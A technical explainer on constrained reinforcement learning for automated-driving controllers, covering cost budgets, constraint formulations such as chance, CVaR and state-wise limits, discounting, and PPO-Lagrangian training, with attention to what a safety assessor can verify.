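# Safety limits for learned driving controllers: constrained reinforcement learning and how an assessor can check them

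## Learned driving controllers and the idea of a cost budget

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error using two separate measures, a reward and a cost. Training makes the reward as large as it can, while the cost must stay under a limit the designer sets beforehand, called the cost budget. For an automated vehicle, the reward is usually progress along the road, and the cost counts something dangerous, such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

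An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for. Before the system carries passengers, its maker normally has to persuade an assessor that it is safe enough. An assessor is a person or body outside the development team who judges whether the evidence supports a safety claim. The maker usually presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. What an assessor may demand depends on local approval rules.

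An assessor can learn very little from reading the few million weights of a neural network, but can test a limit such as "on average, no more than 2.5 seconds of unsafe following distance in every 100 seconds of driving". A cost budget appears to provide such a limit, but it is applied during training, and the assessor needs to know how well it still holds on the road.

### Where learning enters a driving system

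Most driving software works in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Low-level control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can use a trained network for any one of these stages and conventional code for the others, or train a single network to turn sensor data directly into a path or commands. There are also hybrids, such as *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control, a conventional planning method that repeatedly solves a short-horizon optimisation problem as the car moves.

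"Controller" here means any trained function that maps what the car observes to an action or a planned path. The technical word for it is a policy. A learned planner counts, and so do a learned low-level controller and a single network for everything. A learned perception module on its own does not count, because it chooses nothing, though its mistakes still reach the controller as wrong observations. (A limit on following distance is worth little if perception misjudges the distance.)

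Following another vehicle on a motorway will serve as the example throughout. Ten times a second, the policy receives the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing, and outputs an acceleration. The task involves no steering or lane changes.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the network tries accelerations, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring choices more likely. Nobody shows the network the correct acceleration. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts, defines the standard vocabulary. The state $s_t$ is a complete description of the world at step $t$. The policy normally gets only an observation, which omits part of the state. For example, a following car can't observe that the driver in front is about to brake. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action $a_t$,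 and this randomness allows new actions to be tried during training. After each action the environment returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

Many algorithms use a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds (100 steps) from now counts for about 37% of the same reward received now. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, $J_R(\pi)$, which is the average return over the randomness in the traffic and in the policy's actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

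To learn from a thousand-step episode an algorithm has to work out which steps deserve the credit. It does this with a second network, the critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$: the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under the current policy. The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better the expected return becomes if the policy takes action $a$ now, compared with its average behaviour in that state. ($Q$ is the expected return after taking $a$ first.) Policy-gradient methods then adjust the network's weights $\theta$ so that actions with positive advantage become more probable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction to move in:

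$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

The most common method of this family is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates the advantages, and then improves the policy and the critic together on that batch. Because the batch describes the old policy, a large change to the network makes the estimates out of date. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probability of each action and maximises the average of $\min(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective does not increase further if a good action becomes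 more than 20% likelier in one round. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round, but it does not make the policy safe, because a series of small changes can still lead to terrible driving.

### Why a large collision penalty is not a limit

The obvious way to train a controller to drive safely is to reduce its reward when it does something dangerous. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a typical reward, which rises with speed and includes a fixed penalty for a collision and a further penalty for drifting from the lane centre. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), designers often set the collision penalty by hand. Some scale it with the speed of impact, and others penalise a short time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept the same speed and direction. The review also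 found that none of the standards it considered, including ISO 26262 for road-vehicle functional safety, defines safety in a form that a designer could write into a reward.

A large collision penalty does not necessarily prevent frequent crashes. If a policy earns one point per kilometre and loses 1,000 points per collision, it can crash every 2,000 kilometres and still average half a point per kilometre. An ordinary motorist covers that distance in a couple of months, yet this policy scores higher than a parked car, which earns nothing. The designer can raise the penalty, but past some point staying parked scores higher than driving, and the network learns not to drive.

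*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies eight sanity checks to the reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One check uses this kind of arithmetic to find the level of risk at which a reward function gives equal scores to taking a gamble and declining it, then compares that level with what people would accept. Most or all of the reward functions failed each of the first three checks, which include this one.

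The penalty weight therefore sets how much extra progress is enough to justify a given amount of danger. It does not set the total danger the policy accepts, which also depends on how much progress the policy can gain in traffic by taking risks. Some invented numbers for the car-following task show how poorly the weight can predict that total. Suppose that only three policies are possible, and that the designer subtracts 0.2 points for every step spent too close to the vehicle ahead.

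| Policy | Reward per episode | Unsafe steps per episode | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Moderate | 95 | 20 | 91 |
| Pushy | 110 | 200 | 70 |

Training first picks the moderate policy. Then the traffic changes so that tailgating earns more reward, and the pushy policy earns 150 points instead of 110. Its score after the penalty for unsafe steps rises to 110, so training picks it, and unsafe steps go from 20 to 200 although the weight is unchanged. No weight would now make training pick the moderate policy, because the pushy policy scores highest below 0.3 and the relaxed one scores highest above it. The rule "at most 25 unsafe steps, then as much reward as possible" picks the moderate policy of the three in both kinds of traffic.

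Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the general point with an even smaller example. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\sin x$ is instead added to the objective as a weighted penalty, every weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies it but leaves the whole allowance $\epsilon$ unused. The solution to the original problem lies between the two, and no weight reaches it. They acknowledge that a correct weight exists in convex problems, roughly those where the trade-off curve has no dents, but it still has to be found, and deep networks rarely give convex problems. When they required a network to have at least half its parameters at zero, a systematic search for the penalty weight took seven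 full training runs.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had made the same complaint about reinforcement learning in particular: there is no way to convert a desired safety level into the right weight and check the conversion before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that went with their work, puts it in terms of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine at the start and accepts whatever collision rate results. Constrained reinforcement learning fixes the acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it. (That adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, the working part of the most common training method.)

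A budget also makes a relaxed safety requirement easier to spot, which may matter more to an assessor than the mathematics. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a developer who lowers a penalty coefficient has relaxed the safety requirement, yet the change can pass for routine tuning. Raising a budget from 25 to 40 is an obvious relaxation. This does not make a penalty-trained policy more dangerous than a budget-trained one, and an assessor can count unsafe steps in either, but only the budget provides a stated limit to compare the count with.

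### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal version of the idea is older than deep learning. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of problems in which one controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others down. Take an ordinary Markov decision process, add a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ that the environment reports separately from the reward, and add a budget $d$. The problem becomes

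$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under the policy: the expected value of $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T$, with $c_t$ short for the cost at step $t$ and $T$ for the number of steps. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and an infeasible one is not a solution at all, however much reward it earns. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning, and the choice has stuck: *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a recent work on driving, still introduces safe reinforcement learning as a problem that researchers usually model this way.

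Suppose an episode for the car-following policy lasts 1,000 steps, which at ten steps a second is 100 seconds, or about three kilometres at motorway speed. The cost is 1 for each step on which the gap is smaller than a stated minimum and 0 otherwise, and the budget is $d = 25$. A feasible policy is therefore too close to the vehicle ahead for at most 2.5 seconds per episode on average, or 90 seconds per hour of driving. Whether that is acceptable depends on the roads and people involved and cannot be decided by mathematics alone.

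The figures come from Ray and colleagues, who used 1,000-step episodes, a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit of 25 in their experiments with small simulated robots. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses 25 as the native limit for tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a similar benchmark. Nobody derived this benchmark setting from accident data, and Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a choice for the human designer.

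A budget is also hard to interpret without the formula it belongs to. The definition above adds up costs without discounting, but *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, among others, limits a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is unsafe on a fraction $p$ of its steps, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of about $100p$. A limit of 25 then permits unsafe following on a quarter of all steps, ten times the share permitted without discounting. An assessor who reads "cost limit 25" in a safety case first needs to ask for the episode length and the discount factor.

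Critics fairly object that designers who write bad rewards will also write bad costs, so constraints might only move the specification problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues respond, partly by conjecture, that it helps to separate what a machine should do from what it must not do. They argue that a rule such as "do not strike a human" stays the same whatever the machine's job is, so a cost function is more likely than a reward to carry over from one task to the next. That seems plausible for driving, where a minimum gap makes sense on a great many journeys, but it does not help a developer who has chosen the wrong minimum. Even with the right cost, a limit on average cost still allows isolated dangerous moments, which is partly why other forms of constraint exist.

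### Three questions about one budget

The claim that a policy stays within its cost budget can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

1. Did the car keep the budget during training?
2. Does the final policy keep it in the simulator that trained it?
3. Does the car keep it on the road?

Behaviour during training matters most when a real vehicle does the learning, because unsafe driving in a simulator harms nobody. Ray and colleagues measure it by the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. In the car-following example, the average training episode is within budget if this rate is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. They trained their simpler robots for ten million steps, which at ten steps a second would be about 278 hours of driving. A rate of 0.025 would allow nearly seven of those hours at an unsafe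 distance. As they admit, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

The final policy is a single frozen network, but the episodes in the training log came from many earlier networks, so the log is a poor guide to the final policy. Ray and colleagues therefore report the final policy's cost separately from the cost rate. The direct check is to run the frozen network through many new simulated episodes and average the cost. This average is an estimate of $J_C$, which is an expectation and can't be observed directly. The estimate applies only to the policy as tested. Engineers commonly remove the randomness from a policy's actions before deployment, which changes the policy slightly, so they then need to measure the cost again.

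$J_C$ changes when the same network moves from simulation to the road, because it is an expectation over episodes that depend on the surrounding traffic. Suppose simulated drivers rarely cut in but real drivers do so every few minutes. A policy that averaged 20 unsafe steps in simulation might average 60 on the motorway, even with no fault in the training. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue strongly for constraints, concede that a constraint met on the training data need not hold on new data. The assessor's claim is about the car in its ODD, so a simulated figure supports it only as far as the simulated traffic resembles the traffic there.

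## What a cost budget limits and what it leaves open

The budget limits only the average cost per episode, so a policy that meets it could still drive very badly in some episodes, even if real traffic matched the simulator exactly. For example, one car-following policy, A, is too close to the vehicle ahead for 20 steps (two seconds) in every episode. Another, B, keeps its distance in 98% of episodes but tailgates for all 1,000 steps of the other 2%. Both have a mean cost of 20, so both meet the budget of 25.

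*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, and there are others. Some of them rule out policy B, and under at least one, policy A is worse than policy B.

### What a limit on the average promises

With $C$ for the total cost of one episode, the standard budget is $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. This limits the average cost but guarantees little about any one journey. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $P(C \ge x) \le d/x$. If $d = 25$ and each unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode has a cost of 1, at most 2.5% of episodes can be unsafe from start to finish. For costs just above the budget, the bound is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing. For example, a policy that drives too close for 26 steps in 25 of every 26 episodes, and never in the other, has a mean cost of exactly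 25. It satisfies the budget even though it exceeds 25 in 96% of episodes.

With a 0-or-1 cost like the one in the car-following task, the budget becomes a limit on how often something bad happens:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right] \le d.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Dividing both sides by $T$ gives a limit on the share of driving time spent in unsafe states.

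An indicator budget below 1 also limits the probability that a journey contains any unsafe step. By Boole's inequality, this probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so under a budget of 0.01 at most one journey in 100 contains one. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be extremely conservative because unsafe steps tend to come in runs. If each lapse lasts 50 steps, a budget of 0.01 allows only one lapse in 5,000 journeys, even if the designer just wanted fewer than one in 100. A budget of 25 does not limit this probability, because no probability can exceed 1.

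### Limits on the worst journeys

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that go over budget, known as the violation rate:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta.$$

Policy A has a violation rate of 0% and policy B a rate of 2%, so B fails if the limit $\delta$ is 1% and passes if it is 5%. A passenger can learn from this rate how likely a journey is to go over budget, but not by how much, because an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000.

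Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the mean cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, and the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau \;\le\; d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(\tau)$ is the cost that a share $\tau$ of episodes stay at or below. With $\alpha = 5\%$, policy A scores 20. Policy B's worst 5% consists of the 2% of episodes that cost 1,000 and another 3% that cost nothing, so it scores 400 and fails badly. A policy that meets this constraint also has a violation rate of at most $\alpha$, because otherwise every episode in the worst share would cost more than $d$. It can still produce a terrible journey, provided such journeys are rare enough.

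The strictest limit on total cost sets $\delta$ to zero, so that every journey stays within budget with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a running check. The car starts with an allowance of $d$ and subtracts each step's cost, and the allowance must never fall below zero. A car that has already used its 25 unsafe steps must keep its distance for the rest of the journey, but it can't do so if another car cuts in.

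### Limits at every step

A state-wise constraint drops the allowance altogether. In its strict form,

$$P\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

so no step of any journey may cost more than the threshold $\xi$. With $\xi = 0$ the car may never be too close, and both policies fail. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe constraints of this kind as essential for tasks such as autonomous driving. If an assessor relaxes the rule slightly and asks what share of journeys contain any unsafe step, the order of the two policies reverses.

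| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes over the budget of 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 400 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 2% |

Which policy is safer depends on how the minimum gap is defined. If the minimum includes a generous margin, spending two seconds slightly below it does little harm, and B is more dangerous. If the minimum is the shortest gap at which the car could still avoid a crash when the driver ahead brakes hard, A risks a crash on every journey.

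Researchers also use "state-wise" for weaker guarantees. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) starts by requiring compliance at every step and trains by constraining the largest violation in an episode, since if that is zero, the episode has no violations. But its guarantee covers the expected violation, so rare violations remain possible. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) limits the expected total cost separately for each starting state from which some policy could meet the limit.

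Suppose policy B tailgates whenever the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, and 2% of episodes start behind one. The expected cost from those starts is 1,000, so B fails Ma and colleagues' test. But if every start instead has a 2% chance of becoming a bad episode, the expected cost is 20 from every start and B passes. Their constraint stops good starts from compensating for bad ones, but it still averages over what happens after each start. An assessor who finds "state-wise" in a safety case therefore needs to see the formula.

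### The effect of discounting

A limit on the discounted total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]$, gives very little weight to costs late in a journey. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost at step 500 has about 0.0066 times the weight of the same cost at step 0. At ten steps per second, the first ten seconds of a 100-second journey account for 63% of the total weight.

Suppose a policy keeps its distance for 50 seconds and then tailgates for the remaining 50. Its undiscounted cost is 500, twenty times the budget. Its discounted cost is only about 0.65, which would pass a budget of 1 although every journey contains 500 unsafe steps. With discounting, Boole's inequality also no longer limits the chance of an unsafe step, and Wachi and colleagues' proof does not apply.

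Training is often less lopsided than this example, because an algorithm can apply the discounted limit at states throughout the drive, not only at the start. Ma and colleagues do this by drawing states from stored experience. The limit then acts roughly as a rolling restriction on the next ten seconds or so. An assessor still can't infer the share of unsafe time from the discounted cost at the start of the drive.

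Discounting does not weaken a cost limit of zero, because a discounted sum of non-negative costs is zero only when every cost in it is zero, however small the later weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* to replace the requirement "no unsafe step from here onwards" with a condition on a single number that a critic can estimate.

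### Choosing what to count

These formulas take the cost $c_t$ as given, and developers disagree about what it should record. The simplest choice is to count collisions at impact. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does nearly this in the MetaDrive driving simulator, setting the cost to 1 when the car hits something or leaves its lane.

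An impact clearly matters. If each impact adds a cost of 1 and the episode ends at the first one, the total cost is either 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the probability of a crash. An assessor has to check that the episode does end there. Hu and colleagues report an average cost of about 15 per episode for ordinary PPO, so their figure includes repeated events and cannot be a crash probability.

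If the cost function counts only impacts, it assigns the same cost to a near miss as to an empty road. The policy then gets no safety signal until it crashes, and it has fewer crashes to learn from as it improves. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* makes a related point about CMDP methods in busy traffic, where the safety signal near the edge of the permitted region may be too sparse or too weak to guide learning.

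Measures such as the gap and the time to collision register danger earlier, but each misses some cases. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second with three metres between them, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite, but a gap rule catches the danger. A car doing 30 metres per second towards a stationary queue 75 metres ahead satisfies a two-second minimum gap of 60 metres, but it needs 90 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². Its time to collision is 2.5 seconds, short enough for a sensible threshold to catch. A policy that also steers needs a cost for its distance to the road edge, since neither the gap nor the time to collision registers a car drifting towards a ditch.

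Hu and colleagues use a collision cost and also classify states as feasible or infeasible, using rules on speed, time to collision and heading. Rules like these provide far more data for training and testing than crashes do, but they don't establish the link to harm. A developer who sets a budget for short gaps still needs separate evidence about how often short gaps lead to crashes.

A graded cost, such as the number of metres by which the gap falls short, separates slight lapses from serious ones. It also lets the controller trade many slight lapses for one serious one. Ten steps at one metre short have the same total cost as one step at ten metres short, but only the second might make the car hit the one in front.

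### How training handles the stricter forms

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, derived training methods for chance and CVaR constraints on total cost. Both use a Lagrange multiplier as the adjustable fine. For CVaR there is a convenient identity:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

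Training can adjust the extra number $z$ along with the policy and the multiplier. Only episodes whose cost exceeds $z$ contribute to the average, and at the best $z$ these are at most a share $\alpha$ of all episodes. With $\alpha = 5\%$, at least 95% of episodes therefore provide no information about how to reduce the policy's worst costs.

CVaR can also apply to single steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a quantity such as velocity, measured at each state and action, and builds the constraint into the reward at every time step. This suits a speed limit, but it would not distinguish policy A from policy B, because each spends 2% of its steps too close and so the worst 5% of steps has the same mean for both. "The worst 5%" is ambiguous unless the developer says whether it refers to journeys or steps.

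Another approach uses a distributional critic, which estimates a set of quantiles of the return instead of only its mean, so an algorithm can average the worst ones. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* trains several such critics for junctions without traffic lights. Its policy picks the action with the best average over the worst returns (CVaR), which makes it cautious about rare disasters. But the policy maximises CVaR without a stated limit that an assessor could check, and the framework adds a run-time safety filter because the learned policy has no formal guarantee.

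State-wise constraints need more than one multiplier. A single fine charges the same price for risk on an empty motorway as it does fifty metres behind a braking lorry. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes a policy too timid in safe states and still too bold in dangerous ones. *Feasible Actor-Critic* was an early answer. It trains a second network to output a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, using the objective

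$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[-V(s) + \lambda(s)\,(V_C(s) - d)\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $V_C(s)$ is the expected cost. Where $V_C(s)$ is above $d$, the price rises. Where it is below $d$, the price falls towards zero. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing such methods on driving tasks, includes the algorithm because a limit on the average over whole journeys inevitably allows some unsafe ones.

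A network of multipliers is harder to train than a single number, since raising the price at one hazard tends to raise it in safe places nearby. Zhang and colleagues first calculate what the multiplier at each sampled state ought to become,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the discounted number of unsafe steps expected from $s$ and $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. They then fit the network to these targets by ordinary regression. In a task where a simulated robot had to steer around obstacles, the learned price rose in the area around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which matches its longer braking distance.

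This is encouraging, but they tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none of which involves road traffic. Their convergence proof also assumes that return is concave in the policy and cost is convex, and a driving task is unlikely to satisfy that assumption.

### What the stricter forms cost

In some states, no policy can satisfy the safety constraint. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking with deceleration limited to 5 m/s². A car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so at 30 metres per second it needs 90 metres, and if a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead, it will crash under every policy. No finite multiplier can make the constraint hold in such a state, so the multiplier there grows without limit. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a very large multiplier as a sign that the state is infeasible. They set the threshold at 2, chosen by hand to suit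 the scale of their costs.

Other drivers can make a strict rule impossible to keep. If someone pulls in five metres ahead, the gap is immediately too small, whatever the policy does. A car can avoid ever breaking the rule only by staying off the motorway. A threshold that changes with circumstances can address this. Wachi and colleagues include such a threshold among their seven forms, with a changing speed limit as the example. A developer could allow a few seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in. The rule then restricts what the car controls, but the assessor has a longer definition to examine.

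Developers also loosen strict limits to get useful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' theory requires a discounted cost of zero from every starting state, but they raised the limit to 0.1 in their experiments to avoid overly conservative policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, that corresponds to one unsafe step in 1,000, if such steps are spread evenly. Even this small allowance means that the limit no longer forbids unsafe steps and only restricts their average cost.

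Wachi and colleagues expect constraints that must hold with certainty to reduce reward, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* shows a similar trade-off with a weaker guarantee. In one simulated navigation task with a limit of 10% unsafe steps, PPO with a single multiplier averaged 9.8% unsafe steps but exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 test episodes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* exceeded it in 8 and earned roughly a third less reward. Its average was much lower, at 6.1%, so some of the improvement may have come from more cautious driving overall. PPO with a single multiplier and a tighter budget would have been a fairer comparison.

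Hu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They combined an average-cost budget with a requirement that the next five states all be feasible, and their cars reached the destination in 91% of test episodes, compared with 63% for PPO under the average-cost budget alone. The feasibility requirement also added information about speed and time to collision that the collision cost lacked, and training with that information may explain much of the gain.

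### Whether an average suits collisions

The main argument for expected-cost budgets is that they are easy to work with. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost" equals the value of the reward minus $\lambda$ times the value of the cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the constrained problem therefore becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and existing algorithms apply almost unchanged. A violation rate does not separate this way. However, Wachi and colleagues add that per-step constraints are in principle easier to handle than cumulative ones, so some of the present advantage of cost budgets may come from having more ready-made software.

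An average is also the right measure for some quantities. Brake wear adds up over a vehicle's life, and the owner pays about the same whether it happens evenly or in bursts. An average suits comfort less clearly, but a limit on average harsh braking per hour seems reasonable.

Ma and colleagues regard expectation-based limits as unacceptable for safety-critical tasks, because any particular state may be unsafe as long as the others make up for it. For collisions this objection is strong, but it does not rule out every average. Someone responsible for public safety does care about the expected number of crashes across a fleet. If the cost is 1 for a crash and the episode ends there, a budget of three in a million per three-kilometre journey means one crash per million kilometres, which anyone can compare with accident statistics. (Checking so small a number would take an enormous amount of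 driving.)

The average has serious faults because it combines different kinds of events and journeys. A budget that counts short gaps and crashes in the same units lets a policy offset a crash by keeping a better distance elsewhere, so crashes need a separate cost and a far smaller budget. Similarly, when all journeys are pooled, a car that performs very well behind lorries can pass even if it is lethal behind motorcycles. With a separate budget of 25 for journeys behind motorcycles, the version of policy B that tailgates them would fail because its average cost on those journeys is 1,000.

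## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The most common way to train under a cost budget is a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$ and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The multiplier sets the penalty for unsafe steps, and the hard part is finding a value at which the resulting policy meets the budget.

### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

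The method starts from a single expression, the Lagrangian, which combines the return with the constraint:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training maximises $L$ over policies $\pi$ and minimises it over $\lambda \ge 0$. Suppose a car-following policy averages 60 unsafe steps per episode under a budget of 25. Its excess is 35, so $L$ falls by 35 for every unit added to $\lambda$, without limit. If the policy averages 20 unsafe steps, the excess is −5 and raising $\lambda$ would increase $L$, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where $L$ equals the return. The minimum of $L$ over $\lambda$ is therefore minus infinity for every infeasible policy and the policy's own return for every feasible one. Maximising this minimum over policies, $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L$, is the same as solving the original constrained problem.

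Without the condition $\lambda \ge 0$, a policy under budget would also score minus infinity, so the car would have to be too close for exactly 25 steps.

Training works in the opposite order. It looks for the policy that maximizes $L$ for each multiplier, and then for the multiplier that makes this maximum lowest: $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L$. The target is a saddle point $(\pi^*, \lambda^*)$, where no other policy raises $L$ at $\lambda^*$ and no other multiplier lowers $L$ for $\pi^*$. At a saddle point, the policy's cost is at most $d$, and either the multiplier is zero or the cost is exactly $d$. So if the limit restricts the policy at all, the method aims for a cost of exactly $d$, with no safety margin.

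### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to PPO. The version in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record reward and cost separately. A typical batch is 20,000 steps, or 20 car-following episodes.
2. Average the total cost per episode to get an estimate $\hat J_C$.
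3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where $K$ is a step size.
4. Estimate a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$ for each action, and combine them into $(A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. Run the usual PPO update with this combined advantage, and refit two critics, one for reward and one for cost.

With $d = 25$, $K = 0.01$ and a starting price of zero, four rounds might go like this:

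| Round | Measured mean cost | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Suppose that speeding up to stop another car from merging has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 8, meaning eight more unsafe steps than the policy's average behaviour from that state. In the first round, the combined advantage is $3 - 0.35 \times 8 = +0.2$ before rescaling, so PPO makes the action more likely. In the second round, the traffic and the action are the same, but $\lambda$ has risen from 0.35 to 0.55. The combined advantage is now $3 - 0.55 \times 8 = -1.4$, so PPO makes the action less likely. The sign changes at $\lambda = 3/8$.

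Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ turns these scores into 0.15 and −0.90 and can't change their sign. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that without this division a large multiplier would cause excessively large changes to the network and destabilise learning. They also justify the second critic, because a single critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed, whereas separate estimates of reward and cost stay usable at any value of $\lambda$.

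Their version updates the multiplier using the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, although critics usually discount costs. Unsafe steps late in a drive therefore count in full. If the car tailgated for the last 50 seconds of every 100-second episode in a batch, the mean cost would be 500 and $\lambda$ would rise by 4.75 in one round.

The multiplier depends on past rounds as well as the current one. After round 4 the cost is already under budget, but the multiplier is still 0.55, the same as after round 2, when the cost was 45. This lag tends to make the cost and the multiplier oscillate.

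The developer chooses $K$ and a starting value for $\lambda$ instead of a penalty weight. According to OmniSafe's guide to the algorithm, *Lagrangian Methods*, setting either too high can lead to low reward, and setting them too low can lead to violations. The right values also depend on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times larger, so $K$ must also be ten times larger for training to proceed as before. An assessor therefore cannot judge safety from the final multiplier alone, such as $\lambda = 0.55$.

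### From fixed weights to a learned multiplier

The alternating scheme is much older than deep learning. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work on nonlinear programming by Uzawa and colleagues in 1958. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed an influential version for deep reinforcement learning. They trained one critic on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ and updated the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the policy always trains against a nearly constant multiplier.

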